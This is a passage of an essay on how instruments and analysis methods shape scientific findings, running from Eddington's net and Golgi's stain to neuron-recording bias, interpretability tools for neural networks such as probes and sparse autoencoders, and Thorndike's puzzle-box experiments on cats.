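# How instruments shape what a science can find, from laboratory apparatus to tools for inspecting neural networks

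## What it means to say that an instrument shapes what a science finds

An instrument, broadly defined, is any device or procedure that turns the states of a system into data. Examples include a thermometer, a memory test, and a program that searches for patterns inside a neural network. Scientists can observe most of what they study only through instruments, so philosophers have long asked how far the instrument determines the result. Those who say that instruments shape what a science finds hold that they help determine which phenomena a field discovers and which it misses. Versions of this claim range from the nearly obvious to ones that would change what counts as a discovery.

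### Eddington's net

The standard illustration comes from the British astronomer Arthur Eddington's 1938 Cambridge lectures, published as *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (Eddington, 1939). He imagined an ichthyologist who explores the ocean with a net and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. Both conclusions are true of everything he has caught, and he expects them to be true of every future catch.

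An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures, which this net cannot catch. The ichthyologist replies that such creatures are outside ichthyology by definition: "what my net can't catch isn't fish". A more tactful onlooker accepts the definition but points out that the ichthyologist could have reached the rule about length by examining the net, without looking at any fish.

Eddington sided with the tactful onlooker. The catch stands for physical science and the net for the sensory and intellectual equipment with which people obtain it, and he thought some laws of physics are rules about the net. These laws are more secure than ordinary generalisations, because a creature without gills may turn up tomorrow but no catch will ever break the rule about length. If something prevents observers from carrying out the observational procedure exactly as specified, physicists call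 the result a bad observation and do not count it against the law. Eddington based this doctrine on a premise he expected nobody to dispute, stated in his opening chapter, *Scientific Epistemology*, that every item of physical knowledge asserts what a specified observational procedure has yielded or would yield.

Eddington made a much stronger claim, which the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad described in a review, *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1940). Eddington believed that facts about how people observe and think were enough to derive all the fundamental laws of physics. He thought the same facts also gave four pure numbers, including the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's (about 1840) and a number near 137 that fixes the strength of electromagnetic forces.

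Broad accepted that some laws that look like generalisations from experience may follow from the nature of human observers, but he thought that only the detailed argument for each law could settle whether it does. He could not check Eddington's mathematics himself. Expert colleagues told him not to trust it, though he was convinced that they had not studied it at first hand. He also objected that no valid argument leads from purely universal premises to a particular number, so a deduction of 137 needs a premise that already contains a number. The only candidate he could suggest was 4, for the three dimensions of space plus time.

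What happened to the 137 does not help Eddington. According to Kragh (2015), in *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything*, he first derived 136, as 16 + ½ × 16 × (16 − 1). Experiments kept giving a value close to 137, and he then found a theoretical reason to add one. By his own rules this was legitimate, because he held that a clash with experiment exposes a slip in the reasoning. Still, it was the catch that corrected him, after he had inspected the net and got the wrong answer. Most physicists rejected the project. (The measured value is about 137.036, which is not a whole number at all.)

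The tactful onlooker's advice still holds, on Broad's condition that anyone who says an instrument shaped a finding must explain how that particular instrument led to that particular finding. Eddington's net stood for the whole of human sensing and thinking, which nobody can exchange for another. A laboratory instrument is more like an ordinary net, which an ichthyologist can exchange for a finer one to learn whether fish the first net missed can be caught.

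### Selection, form, production

The parable supports only the weakest of three claims, namely that an instrument *selects* among things that are there anyway. A little notation shows what this adds to the commonplace that no tool sees everything. Let f(x) be the share of sea-creatures that have length x, and let r(x) be the chance that the net retains a creature of that length. The lengths in the catch then follow

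g(x) = r(x) f(x) / C,

where C is whatever constant makes the shares add up to one. More fishing gives a better estimate of g. Where r is zero it reveals nothing about f, and where r is merely small, the ichthyologist can work back to f only if he knows r from some other source. The commonplace amounts to the remark that some fish get away. The selection claim is that the same kinds of fish get away every time, and that the catch itself need carry no trace of them.

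People can test the claim that a net selects which fish they find. They can fish the same water with a different net, or release small fish into a tank and see whether the net catches any. If nets of very different designs produce similar catches, or if the net catches the released fish as often as it should, the claim fails for fish of that kind.

The formula also suggests that Eddington divided his two generalisations too neatly. Suppose that most sea-creatures without gills are tiny. Then they slip through the mesh too, and "all sea-creatures have gills" depends heavily on the net. But nobody could deduce this generalisation from the mesh alone, because they would also have to know how size and gills are related in the sea. This probably makes such cases harder to detect in practice.

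A stronger claim is that the instrument *fixes the form* in which things appear. Eddington had material for this too. What counts as one part of a whole, he argued in a later chapter that Broad summarises, depends on the scheme of analysis. For the anatomist a thigh-bone is one part of the body and a single cell is not, and for the physiologist it is the other way round. Another of his examples, the analysis of a complex wave into simple ones, is closer to what data analysts do. Fourier analysis rewrites a signal as a sum of sine waves, and it succeeds with practically any signal an engineer is likely to meet. Given a voltage that flips back and forth between +1 and −1, it returns

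(4/π) (sin t + sin 3t / 3 + sin 5t / 5 + …),

an endless series, although the circuit behind the voltage may contain nothing but a switch. Every term in the series is correct. The mistake would be to infer that the circuit makes sine waves because the analysis found sine waves, when the analysis had no other kind of answer to give. A scheme that used square waves as its elements would have returned a single term.

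A full Fourier series contains the whole signal, so the familiar point that limited tools miss things does not apply here. There would be evidence that the form comes from the instrument if the same form appeared whatever the input, including material known to lack it, or if a rival scheme fitted equally well but yielded different parts. There would be evidence that the form comes from the thing being studied if it appeared when it could have failed to. For example, a tuning fork gives a Fourier series with almost all its weight on one term, and that brevity is a fact about the fork. It is a further dispute whether brevity makes one description the correct one or whether several can be correct from different standpoints, a view known as perspectivism.

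The strongest claim is that the instrument *produces* effects that would not exist without it. Eddington makes this case in a chapter titled "Discovery or Manufacture?", in a passage that Orzel quotes in *Eddington, Neutrinos, and the Changing of Meaning by Context*. An artist proposes that a human head exists inside a rough block of marble, which seems absurd until he uncovers the head with a chisel. Eddington asked whether Ernest Rutherford had made the atomic nucleus concrete in the same way. He did not believe in neutrinos, but he refused to bet against them because experimenters might be skilful enough to make some. He wrote that one can let through only what is observationally true either by exposing a false assertion or by altering things until the assertion is true.

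Orzel, an experimental physicist, thought this argument sounded deep but meant little. That is probably fair if the argument is a general suspicion of experiments, but the question can have an answer when it is about a particular experiment. The artist could have carved a horse from the same block as easily as a head, whereas a physicist who fires particles at gold foil does not choose the angles at which they bounce back. An effect looks like a product of the instrument if it follows the investigator's settings or expectations, if it shrinks as the disturbance shrinks, or if it appears when there is nothing to observe. It looks like a discovery if methods that disturb the object in unrelated ways all find it.

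The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) describes a test of that kind. Rutherford and a rival investigator, Pettersson, were both investigating whether certain elements emit charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Observers in each laboratory watched a screen for the faint flashes that such particles cause. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes from silicon and some other elements, but Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated the normal set-up with one in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both conditions, which showed that the flashes came from the observers, who were themselves part of the instrument.

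Producing something with an instrument is not in itself an error, however. The marble head is real once it has been carved, and the philosopher Ian Hacking has argued that experimenters regularly create phenomena that are no less real for having been created. The error is to think that the head was already in the uncarved block. An artefact is a result that comes from the instrument or the analysis but is wrongly attributed to the system under study.

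Evidence that an instrument leaves things out is not evidence that it created what it did report. It is tempting to infer the second from the first, and Eddington moved from the net, which selects, to the chisel, which produces, within a single book. The two problems also have different remedies. A finer mesh helps with selection, but a more powerful instrument may only make things worse if it produces what it reports.

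### What the instrument takes for granted

All three claims differ from the thesis that observation is *theory-laden*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this thesis with a thermometer. Someone who concludes from a reading that a patient has a fever relies on theoretical claims about how that kind of thermometer behaves in those conditions. If those claims are false, her conclusion loses its support, even if she has never heard of them. In 1958 the philosopher Norwood Hanson argued that seeing is theory-laden, and the point also applies to data from equipment.

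We can usually state an instrument's assumptions more exactly. A built-in assumption is a condition that a system must meet for the instrument to register it correctly. Broad reports an example from Eddington's discussion of length. Physicists need a standard of length that they can reproduce anywhere, and Eddington thought it had to be a material structure, such as the lattice of a particular crystal. But they cannot reproduce that structure in a strong electric or magnetic field. Suppose a physicist photographs an electron's track to find out how such a field bends its path. She can legitimately measure the track's curvature on the plate, because the plate is outside the field. But if she then states the curvature of the electron's own path, she applies the standard inside the field, where its definition rules out its use, and she could not detect this mistake from the photograph.

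Philosophers used to see theory-ladenness as a threat to objectivity. Many now hold, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that correct assumptions do no harm, and that without some assumptions we could not even recognise a number in a notebook as a temperature. This seems right, but it leaves open what to do when nobody has checked an assumption. The problem is especially awkward when all the support for the assumption comes from the instrument that relies on it. If a method can report its results only as sine waves, for example, even a thousand such reports are no evidence that the world contains sine waves.

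It also matters where the assumption enters. To locate it, it helps to use the distinction that James Bogen and James Woodward drew in 1988 between *data*, the records that an instrument produces, and *phenomena*, the stable effects that investigators infer from data and that theories explain. The melting of lead at about 327.5 °C is a phenomenon. The individual thermometer readings behind it are data. They differ slightly from one another, and no theory of metals could predict each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how many things affect data with Bernard Katz's recordings of electrical activity in nerves. His numbers depended on the nerve, but also on the quirks of his galvanometers, where he had inserted the electrodes, the decay of the tissue, and the heavy tread of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside.

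An instrument can therefore shape a finding at two points, when it produces the data and when researchers infer the phenomenon from the data. The coloured brain images of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) involve both. The scanner picks up radio signals from protons, and software uses them to estimate blood oxygen. The software then turns these estimates into a map of brain activity using further assumptions about how blood flow relates to the firing of neurons, so the image is mostly inference, although readers take it for a picture.

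People can also filter at the later point. In April 1912 Robert Millikan, who was measuring the charge of the electron with drops of oil, wrote "Publish" beside his data for one drop. He then calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other good results, and wrote "Won't work". He published neither the result nor a reason for leaving it out. He may have had a good reason, but readers of the published values could not know that anything was missing.

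Bogen and Woodward also held that data remain tied to the experiment that produced them. Sabina Leonelli has disputed this, arguing that well-packaged data can serve investigators in quite different settings. If she is right, a second group can analyze the same records in another way, which is one of the easier ways to find out what the first analysis contributed to the result.

### What there is to observe in a neural network

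A neural network computes its output in a series of steps, its *layers*. In the simplest kind, each layer takes in a list of numbers h and computes a new list

h′ = σ(Wh + b),

where W and b hold values that the network acquired in training and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers of a language model are more complicated, but they too turn lists of numbers into lists of numbers. The list that a network computes at one layer for one input is an *activation*. In a large model it can have thousands of entries.

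People who study neural networks can get reliable data more easily than Katz could. They can read every entry of an activation, they get practically the same numbers when they run the same input again, and footsteps on the stairs don't disturb their measurements. But a reader can't make sense of several thousand raw numbers. Instruments in this field therefore contribute mostly between the data and the phenomenon, when someone moves from a table of activations to a statement such as "this network keeps track of the day of the week".

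The day of the week is an example of a *concept*, meaning a property of the input that a network may represent. Much of the work on concepts starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space. The picture behind it is geometric. An activation with three entries is a point in ordinary space, and one with several thousand entries is a point in a space with that many axes. If the hypothesis is true, every concept c has its own fixed direction v_c, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum

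h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …,

in which each weight is the strength of one concept in the input. All French text, say, would push the activation the same way, whatever the text was about. This is a claim about networks and it could be false, or true of some concepts only. Weekdays run in a cycle, and a network might well arrange them around a circle, which no single direction can capture.

Researchers mostly use three kinds of tool to look for concepts in a neural network. A *probe* is a small classifier that an investigator trains on the network's activations to predict a label she has chosen. A *sparse autoencoder* is a model that learns to rebuild each activation using only a few units from a very large set. In an *intervention*, the investigator changes an internal state of the network and observes the effect on the output.

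### The microscope comparison

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, get their favourite comparison, with the microscope, from *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert and colleagues. *Zoom In* observed that some sciences changed in kind when a new instrument let people see at a finer scale. Its leading example was the microscope, which let biologists study living things as assemblies of cells. The essay proposed studying networks the same way, by closely examining individual neurons and the connections between them, and did this with an image classifier called InceptionV1.

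"Zoom In" makes three claims, all of which it calls speculative: networks consist of *features*, which correspond to directions in activation space; weights connect features to form *circuits*; and similar features and circuits recur in different networks. If these claims held up, interpretability could become something like an empirical natural science, with features in the place of cells. The paper accepts that early results would often be qualitative, since the discovery of cells was a qualitative result too.

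Some instruments reveal what is already there, though they may miss some of it, while others help produce what scientists observe. People usually think of microscopes as the first kind, but some microscopes can also alter what is being studied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hacking's view that people see with a microscope, not through it, and the example of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which scientists use both to form images of atoms and to move them. One of the main methods in *Zoom In* also helped produce what the researchers observed. To find out what a neuron responds to, they had a program adjust an image step by step until the neuron responded strongly. They then examined the resulting image, which nobody had shown the network in training.

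Besides making such pictures, Olah and colleagues studied neurons that seemed to detect curves by looking at which photographs activated them, testing them on artificial curves, and reading the weights that led into them. They also built their own curve detectors by setting weights by hand. Agreement between such different methods is evidence against the instrument having produced the finding. Another neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, so if features are the basic units of a network, single neurons are not always the right place to look for them.

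They also took a caution from the history of cells. In 1839 Theodor Schwann summed up what microscopists had learned in three claims about cells. Readers today would recognise two of them from school. The third, that cells form freely out of a fluid much as crystals do, was wrong, even though the cells Schwann was looking at were real.

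## What an apparatus filters out before anyone looks

The formula for the catch in Eddington's net holds for any instrument that registers some things more readily than others. With p(x) for the true distribution of a property such as the firing rate of neurons, and s(x) for the chance of registration, it reads

p_obs(x) = p(x) s(x) / S,

where S, the average of s(x) over the whole population, is the share of the population that the instrument picks up.

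An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a patch of brain contains 1,000 neurons, which signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Of these, 900 fire 0.1 spikes a second and 100 fire 5 a second. A researcher records for ten minutes and keeps only cells with at least 100 spikes, because with fewer she cannot tell a cell from background noise. A fast cell produces about 3,000 spikes and a slow one about 60, so she keeps the fast cells and almost none of the slow ones. She reports a mean of 5 spikes a second, but the true mean is (900 × 0.1 + 100 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.59.

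Nothing in her data looks wrong, and a second ten-minute session would give 5 again. But if she recorded for twenty minutes, the slow cells would produce about 120 spikes each. Most of these cells would then pass, and the mean would drop to about 0.6 even though the neurons' behavior hadn't changed.

The size of the error follows from the formula:

observed mean − true mean = Cov(x, s) / S,

where Cov(x, s), the covariance, measures how far x and the chance of registration rise and fall together. Here it is 0.441 / 0.1 = 4.41, which is the gap between 0.59 and 5. An instrument can therefore miss 99 items in 100 and still give the right mean, as long as what it misses has nothing to do with x.

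Researchers usually correct for this by weighting each registered item by 1/s(x), so an item with a one-in-ten chance of being registered counts ten times. As with the net, this works only if they know s(x) from another source, and it amplifies noise where s(x) is small. Whether a sample is biased depends on the question, so sometimes no correction is needed. The 100 fast cells in the example are a poor sample of neurons, but because they produce about 85% of all the spikes, they are still a fair sample of spikes.

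### One stain, two theories

Camillo Golgi's stain for nervous tissue was useful because it coloured only a small share of the neurons in a block. The stains of the mid-nineteenth century, hematoxylin and carmine, did not work well on nervous tissue, according to the Nobel Prize's *Camillo Golgi*. Golgi, an Italian physician, found a better one in 1873 and named it the black reaction. He soaked blocks of preserved tissue in silver nitrate, according to The Scientist, and whole nerve cells stood out, from the tips of their branches to the ends of their long output fibres, the axons. Neurons lie so close together that colouring all of them would have left a solid black mass.

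Golgi and the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal both relied on this stain, and they shared the Nobel Prize in 1906. According to De Carlos and Borrell (2007), the two men defended conflicting theories in their Nobel lectures. Golgi believed that axons join into one diffuse network, while Cajal believed each nerve cell is a separate unit.

Ramón y Cajal and Golgi disagreed about particular places in the tissue. In the cerebellum, small star-shaped cells send fibres towards the large Purkinje cells. In *The structure and connexions of neurons*, Ramón y Cajal (1906) described these fibres as ending in a nest around the body of the Purkinje cell, and concluded that nerve cells are related "in contiguity but not in continuity". In *The neuron doctrine*, Golgi (1906) held that the same fibres only pass close to the Purkinje cells and run on into the network in the layer below.

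Golgi, who invented the silver stain, conceded that in silver preparations one can follow a cell's branches a long way without detecting any fusion with another cell. He added that it was easy to understand how the idea of separate cells had taken hold when people first saw such preparations. In effect, he was explaining his rival's theory as a by-product of his own stain. He also argued that investigators considered the cells of the embryo independent only because they could not prove that closer connections existed.

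This was a reasonable worry about a real limit. *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine* (Bock, 2013) describes reticularists like Golgi as insisting that axons physically join one cell to another. Golgi was less definite in his lecture, where he said that in so fine a network an impulse could pass between fibres that only touched. But he also wrote that he could not abandon "the idea of a unitary action of the nervous system", an idea that did not come from the stain.

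Ramón y Cajal had better support. He studied embryos and young animals as well as adults, in many parts of the nervous system, and he found the same endings with a second stain, Paul Ehrlich's methylene blue. If two unrelated stains show a fibre ending in the same place, the silver stain probably did not create the ending. But he viewed both stains through a light microscope, which cannot separate objects much less than 200 nanometres apart. The gap at a typical junction between neurons is about 20 nanometres, so s(x) for that gap was zero with either stain. The blog essay *Golgi and Cajal Continuity Vs Contact* (2022) credits the electron microscope with proving him right many years later.

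The stain determined what both men could see, yet they studied the same kind of preparation carefully for decades and drew opposite conclusions. Golgi explained how his stain had encouraged the idea of separate cells, but that did not refute the idea. Explaining how an instrument led people to a belief gives them a reason to check it with another instrument, and in this case the belief survived the check.

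### Neurons too quiet to record

In the invented example, a rule about spike counts removed the slow neurons, and something similar happens in real recordings. According to the magazine Nautilus, scientists began recording single neurons with small metal electrodes in the 1930s, and they observed cells that fired tens to hundreds of spikes a second. A small minority of neurons in the cortex now appears to produce most of the activity. An electrode outside a cell can detect it only when it fires, so early experimenters were bound to find the busy minority first.

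The evidence that most neurons rarely or never fire comes largely from methods that can find a cell without detecting a spike. For example, an experimenter can seal a glass pipette onto whichever neuron it touches and wait to see whether the neuron fires. Neuroscientists have called cells that electrodes tend to miss "dark neurons", by analogy with dark matter. Published estimates of the share of neurons that are silent or nearly silent range from 60 to 90%.

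In *Silent Neurons*, Neuroskeptic (2019) discusses Saak Ovsepian's argument that most nerve cells in the intact brain are permanently silent, and finds it unconvincing. "Permanently" is hard to support. If a cell fires at random at an average rate λ, the chance that it stays silent for a time T is e^(−λT). A cell that fires once an hour on average therefore has an 85% chance of staying silent through a ten-minute recording. If cells fire rarely, we should expect to find many silent ones in short sessions. Only much longer recordings, or recordings across many different situations, could separate rare firing from none.

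Cells that contribute so few spikes may not be safe to ignore. Experiments on rodents that NYU Langone describes suggest that, among the cells recorded in the front of the cortex and in one other region, the least active during a task may matter most for doing it correctly. If that is right, the fast cells are a poor sample of what the task depends on, even though they are a fair sample of the spikes.

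### Electrodes against imaging

*Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) examines what electrodes filter out by comparing electrode recordings from the visual cortex of mice with two-photon calcium imaging. In this method, a microscope measures the glow of a protein that brightens when calcium enters an active cell. Imaging can find any cell that carries the protein, whether or not the cell fires. But imaging also filters, because single spikes barely show and rapid bursts show far too strongly. In cells recorded with both methods at once, imaging detected no event for about 75% of the tenth-of-a-second intervals that contained a spike.

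The team compared 41,578 imaged neurons from 170 mice with 11,030 electrode units from 52 other mice. (A unit is a set of spikes that software attributes to one neuron.) All the mice were awake and free to run on a disc, and they saw the same moving gratings, still gratings, photographs and film clips. Both methods gave similar results for which stimuli neurons preferred, such as fast or slow gratings. However, a larger share of neurons responded to every kind of stimulus in the electrode recordings, and the responsive neurons were more selective in the imaging data.

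The disagreement could change a conclusion about the mouse's visual cortex. An earlier study with the imaging data found that only about 10% of neurons responded reliably to all four kinds of stimulus and that the largest class responded reliably to none, which suggested that standard accounts of visual neurons did not fit much of this area. When Siegle and colleagues ran the same analysis on the electrode data, about 40% of the units responded to all four, and no units fell into the class that responded to none.

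Neuron counts gave reason to suspect that the probes were recording only a selected subset of nearby cells. If a probe detects spikes within 50 micrometres, its average yield of 116 units implies about 42,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, whereas anatomists count about 90,000 of the relevant type, so more than half seem to be missing. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed distance, since the volume grows with the square of the distance. A detection distance of 34 micrometres would remove the shortfall.

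Matching the two samples for cortical layer or for running made almost no difference to the gaps between the imaging and electrode data, and electrode recordings from mice that carried the imaging protein ruled out the protein as the cause. The team then used a model of the calcium signal to turn electrode spikes into simulated imaging data. This cut the gap in selectivity from 0.41 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 means that two distributions are identical and 1 that they do not overlap, but it did not change the gap in responsiveness. Keeping only the most active imaged neurons, between 7 and 39% depending on the area, made responsiveness match but widened the gap in selectivity, because the most active neurons were also the most selective.

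Misassigned spikes, rather than selection, caused some of the discrepancy. Software sometimes assigns one neuron's spikes to a quiet neighbour, which then seems to respond to stimuli that don't affect it. The two methods matched best on both measures when the team kept only units with no detectable contamination, though imaging still showed higher selectivity.

The team could also make the classes of neurons look much alike in the two datasets by raising the threshold for a reliable response from 25% of trials to 40% in the electrode data only. Adjusting one number could not easily produce agreement across many classes, so this is decent evidence that the underlying pattern is similar. But they chose the number to minimise the difference and did not claim that either dataset was the ground truth. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with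 calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, also found discrepancies between spikes and fluorescence in matched groups of neurons, including in the selectivity of single cells.

### Reading a neuron from its favourite sentences

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, however weak its activation, so the raw data exclude none of them. Researchers still introduce selection when they choose which inputs to run and which results to look at.

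A common way to interpret a unit is to run many texts or images through the network and read the few that activate the unit most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on BERT, a 2018 Google language model that is small by later standards. When they used 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. When they used sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. With sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

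Each reading was accurate for the dataset it came from, as the ichthyologist's rules were for his catch. The method filters twice, since the dataset contains only some of the sentences people could write, and the researcher reads only ten of those, or about 0.006% of a dataset of 164,246.

To learn how common the problem was, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern, without telling them whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-sentence sets for randomly chosen neurons, 82% of those for random directions in activation space, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The figure for random directions is the most damaging, because nobody had any reason to think that a random direction stood for a concept. Across the study's four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns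 on average.

This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so each has a different group of neighbours at the far end of a given direction. Annotators contributed too, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

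The proposed remedy, repeating the analysis on several datasets, can confirm real findings as well as expose false ones. The team checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activity rose. Within a single dataset, this held for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is far more than expected by chance, so BERT does seem to have some directions with a stable meaning.

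However, all four datasets are samples of English, and a pattern that holds in them might not hold in a fifth. Adding datasets also doesn't remove the second filter. To get around it, a researcher has to read sentences from the whole range of a unit's activity, including the middle, where the unit may have most of its effect and the pattern is usually harder to name.

### Picked examples

Researchers also filter results when they choose which ones to publish. *Zoom In*, the essay that compared interpretability with microscopy, based its argument on a few chosen neurons and circuits, with no statistical correction for the many others it could have shown. OpenAI has published a large collection of the same kind of computer-adjusted images that the essay used. In a random handful from a network's deeper layers, most are much harder to describe than the ones in papers.

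Bolukbasi's team found patterns in 14% of the sets of random sentences. At that rate, someone who read 768 random sets, one for each neuron in BERT's last layer, could expect to find a pattern in more than 100 of them. That would be enough to fill an impressive figure with patterns that have nothing to do with the neurons.

How much it matters that researchers select clear cases depends on the claim. A single well-tested curve detector proves that curve detectors exist, however it was found. The tests on curve detectors were unusually thorough. But *Zoom In* also proposed that networks consist of such features, and a selection of clear cases cannot support a claim about the whole network. Similarly, if researchers mostly study tasks so simple that a person can guess the mechanism in advance, their successes provide little evidence about tasks whose mechanism nobody can guess.

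The standard correction is to choose units at random, report how many were examined, and demand stronger evidence when testing many hypotheses. This gives an unbiased estimate of what is typical, but it is a poor way to find rare things. If one neuron in a thousand mattered for some dangerous behaviour, a random sample of 25 would have about a 2.5% chance of including one. People who search for rare mechanisms therefore have to pick their cases, and they should not present those cases as typical.

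### Signals that take up little variance

Even a researcher who uses every unit and many inputs usually has to compress thousands of numbers into a few. The most common method, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Researchers keep the first few directions and discard the rest. In the selection formula, x is now a signal's variance, and s(x) is close to zero when x is small.

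Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, argue that looking at only the first few principal components can hide half of what a network does. In their example, a small network learned to report two properties of a string of binary inputs. One was easy, since a weighted sum of the inputs was enough to compute it, and the other was highly non-linear. Tests on new inputs confirmed that the network had learned both perfectly. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The first few principal components clearly separated the inputs by the easy property but showed hardly any trace of the hard one.

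Variance grows with the square of a signal's size, so a tenfold difference in variance means the hard signal was about a third as large as the easy one. The next layer can make up that difference with a larger weight, so a signal's size is a poor guide to its importance.

Comparisons between networks go wrong in the same way. Representational similarity analysis measures how far apart a network places each pair of inputs, then compares these distances across networks. By this measure, a network that computed both properties looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

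Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons for the gap between easy and hard properties. Networks tend to learn easy properties first, and what they learn first takes up more of their internal representation. When the researchers trained a network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed. A network can also compute a non-linear property in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads the signal over more dimensions. The researchers could measure this second effect only because they already knew all the ways to compute the property, which nobody knows for a brain or a large language model.

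Switching to measures of similarity that depend less on variance, such as the angle between activations, gave similar results. A method that ignored variance altogether would treat noise and signal equally, and in this small network all but two dimensions have no effect on the output. Sparse autoencoders do not solve the problem either, because training rewards them for reconstructing the largest parts of an activation, and they leave a remainder that nobody has explained.

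Interventions are more promising because they test whether even a small signal affects behaviour. But researchers normally choose what to intervene on using methods that overlook small signals, so they can confirm that a candidate matters without learning which candidates they missed. A strong intervention on one signal can also mask the contribution of another, which makes a partial mechanism look like the only one.

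In the worst case, no ordinary analysis of activations would find the signal. Lampinen and colleagues use the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step is systematic, but the intermediate states look meaningless to anyone without the key. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, which is some reason to expect that ordinary training produces more readable networks.

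Their main recommendation is to start from behaviour. If a researcher knows that the small network outputs two properties and finds that the dominant signal controls only one of them, she knows to keep looking. She can do this because the network has only two outputs, whereas a language model can produce any text, and nobody has a complete list of what it can do.

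## How the task and the scoring rule decide which abilities show

A researcher who starts from behaviour, as Lampinen and colleagues recommend, still has to elicit and record it. Psychologists usually do this with an *experimental paradigm*, a standard task with a set-up, permitted responses and a scoring rule, which they reuse across many studies. People who test AI systems do the same. A paradigm is an instrument in the same sense as an electrode, because it turns the state of an animal, a child or a model into data. The set-up limits what the subject can perceive and do. The list of permitted responses determines which of the subject's actions are recorded, and the scoring rule reduces those to a number.

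Let k be the share of subjects that have some ability, d the chance that a subject with the ability passes the task, and f the chance that a subject without it passes anyway. Then

pass rate = k d + (1 − k) f.

A pass rate of 20% could mean that one subject in five has the ability and the task detects it perfectly, that every subject has the ability but shows it only a fifth of the time, or that none has it and a fifth found some other way to pass. Testing more subjects gives a better estimate of the pass rate but doesn't show which explanation is right. Psychologists who agree on the pass rates have argued for decades about how often subjects with the ability pass and how often subjects without it do.

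### Why paradigms last

The historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger (2015) argues in *Experimental Systems* that scientists usually work with an *experimental system*, a set of materials, devices and skills that a laboratory uses over and over with small changes, rather than with single experiments. He quotes the biologist François Jacob, who thought that the choice of system determines how much freedom an experimenter has, which questions they can ask and often what type of answer they can get.

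In an earlier essay with the same title, Rheinberger (2004) divides such a system into technical objects, which the researchers already understand, and "epistemic things", the vague targets they are trying to learn about. The technical objects limit how researchers can conceive of the target, but also let them work on it before anyone can define it. In the 1950s Paul Zamecnik's laboratory was trying to get amino acids into proteins in a test tube. This work led to the discovery of transfer RNA, which the system had not been built to look for. Biologists then used transfer RNA to help decipher the genetic code.

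Zamecnik also explained why laboratories don't switch set-ups. When a colleague described his work on yeast at a 1955 symposium, Zamecnik replied that he would like to study that too, but was reminded of a man who wanted to use a new boomerang and could not throw the old one away. The better researchers know a set-up, the more they can get out of it and the more they lose by switching. Their old results also serve as a baseline for new ones.

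Rheinberger argues that an experimental system produces discoveries only while it stays loose enough to give unexpected results. If it becomes too rigid, it turns into a testing facility. A *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, is rigid on purpose, because scores are comparable only if the test stays the same. Benchmarks are therefore probably better at ranking models than at revealing abilities that their designers had not thought of.

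### Cats in boxes and apes in the open

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike, in *Animal Intelligence* (1898), designed his experimental method to avoid a selection effect. Most beliefs about animal minds came from anecdotes. He complained that dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody writes to a scientific magazine about it, but when one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story spreads.

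Thorndike put hungry cats, one at a time, into boxes about 20 inches long, with food visible outside. A simple act, such as clawing a loop of string or turning a button, opened the door. He timed each escape and repeated the trial until the time was short and steady. Cat 12 took 160 seconds on its first trial in box A, then 30, then 90, and was down to 7 seconds by the twenty-fourth.

Thorndike treated the shape of these curves as evidence about reasoning. If a cat worked out how the door opened, its escape time should drop suddenly and stay low. The curves for difficult boxes sloped down gradually instead, so he concluded that cats hit on the right movement by accident and that the pleasure of success slowly stamped it in. He also showed that accident could explain some celebrated feats, such as cats opening latched doors, which earlier writers had attributed to an understanding of how doors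 work. He shut eight cats in a box with a thumb-latch. Five got out while scrambling wildly, and three of these eventually learned to go straight for the latch.

This still looks sound as an answer to the anecdotes. But the wider conclusion, that the animals could not reason at all, depended on a scoring rule under which reasoning could hardly show. Some cats improved abruptly in the easier boxes. Thorndike did not count this as reasoning, because a single success might fix a simple act in a cat's memory without any inference. He would have counted only an abrupt improvement in a complicated box. But he had hidden parts of the mechanism in several boxes. In one, the string ran outside through a hole at the back, and the cat could see only the loop at its end.

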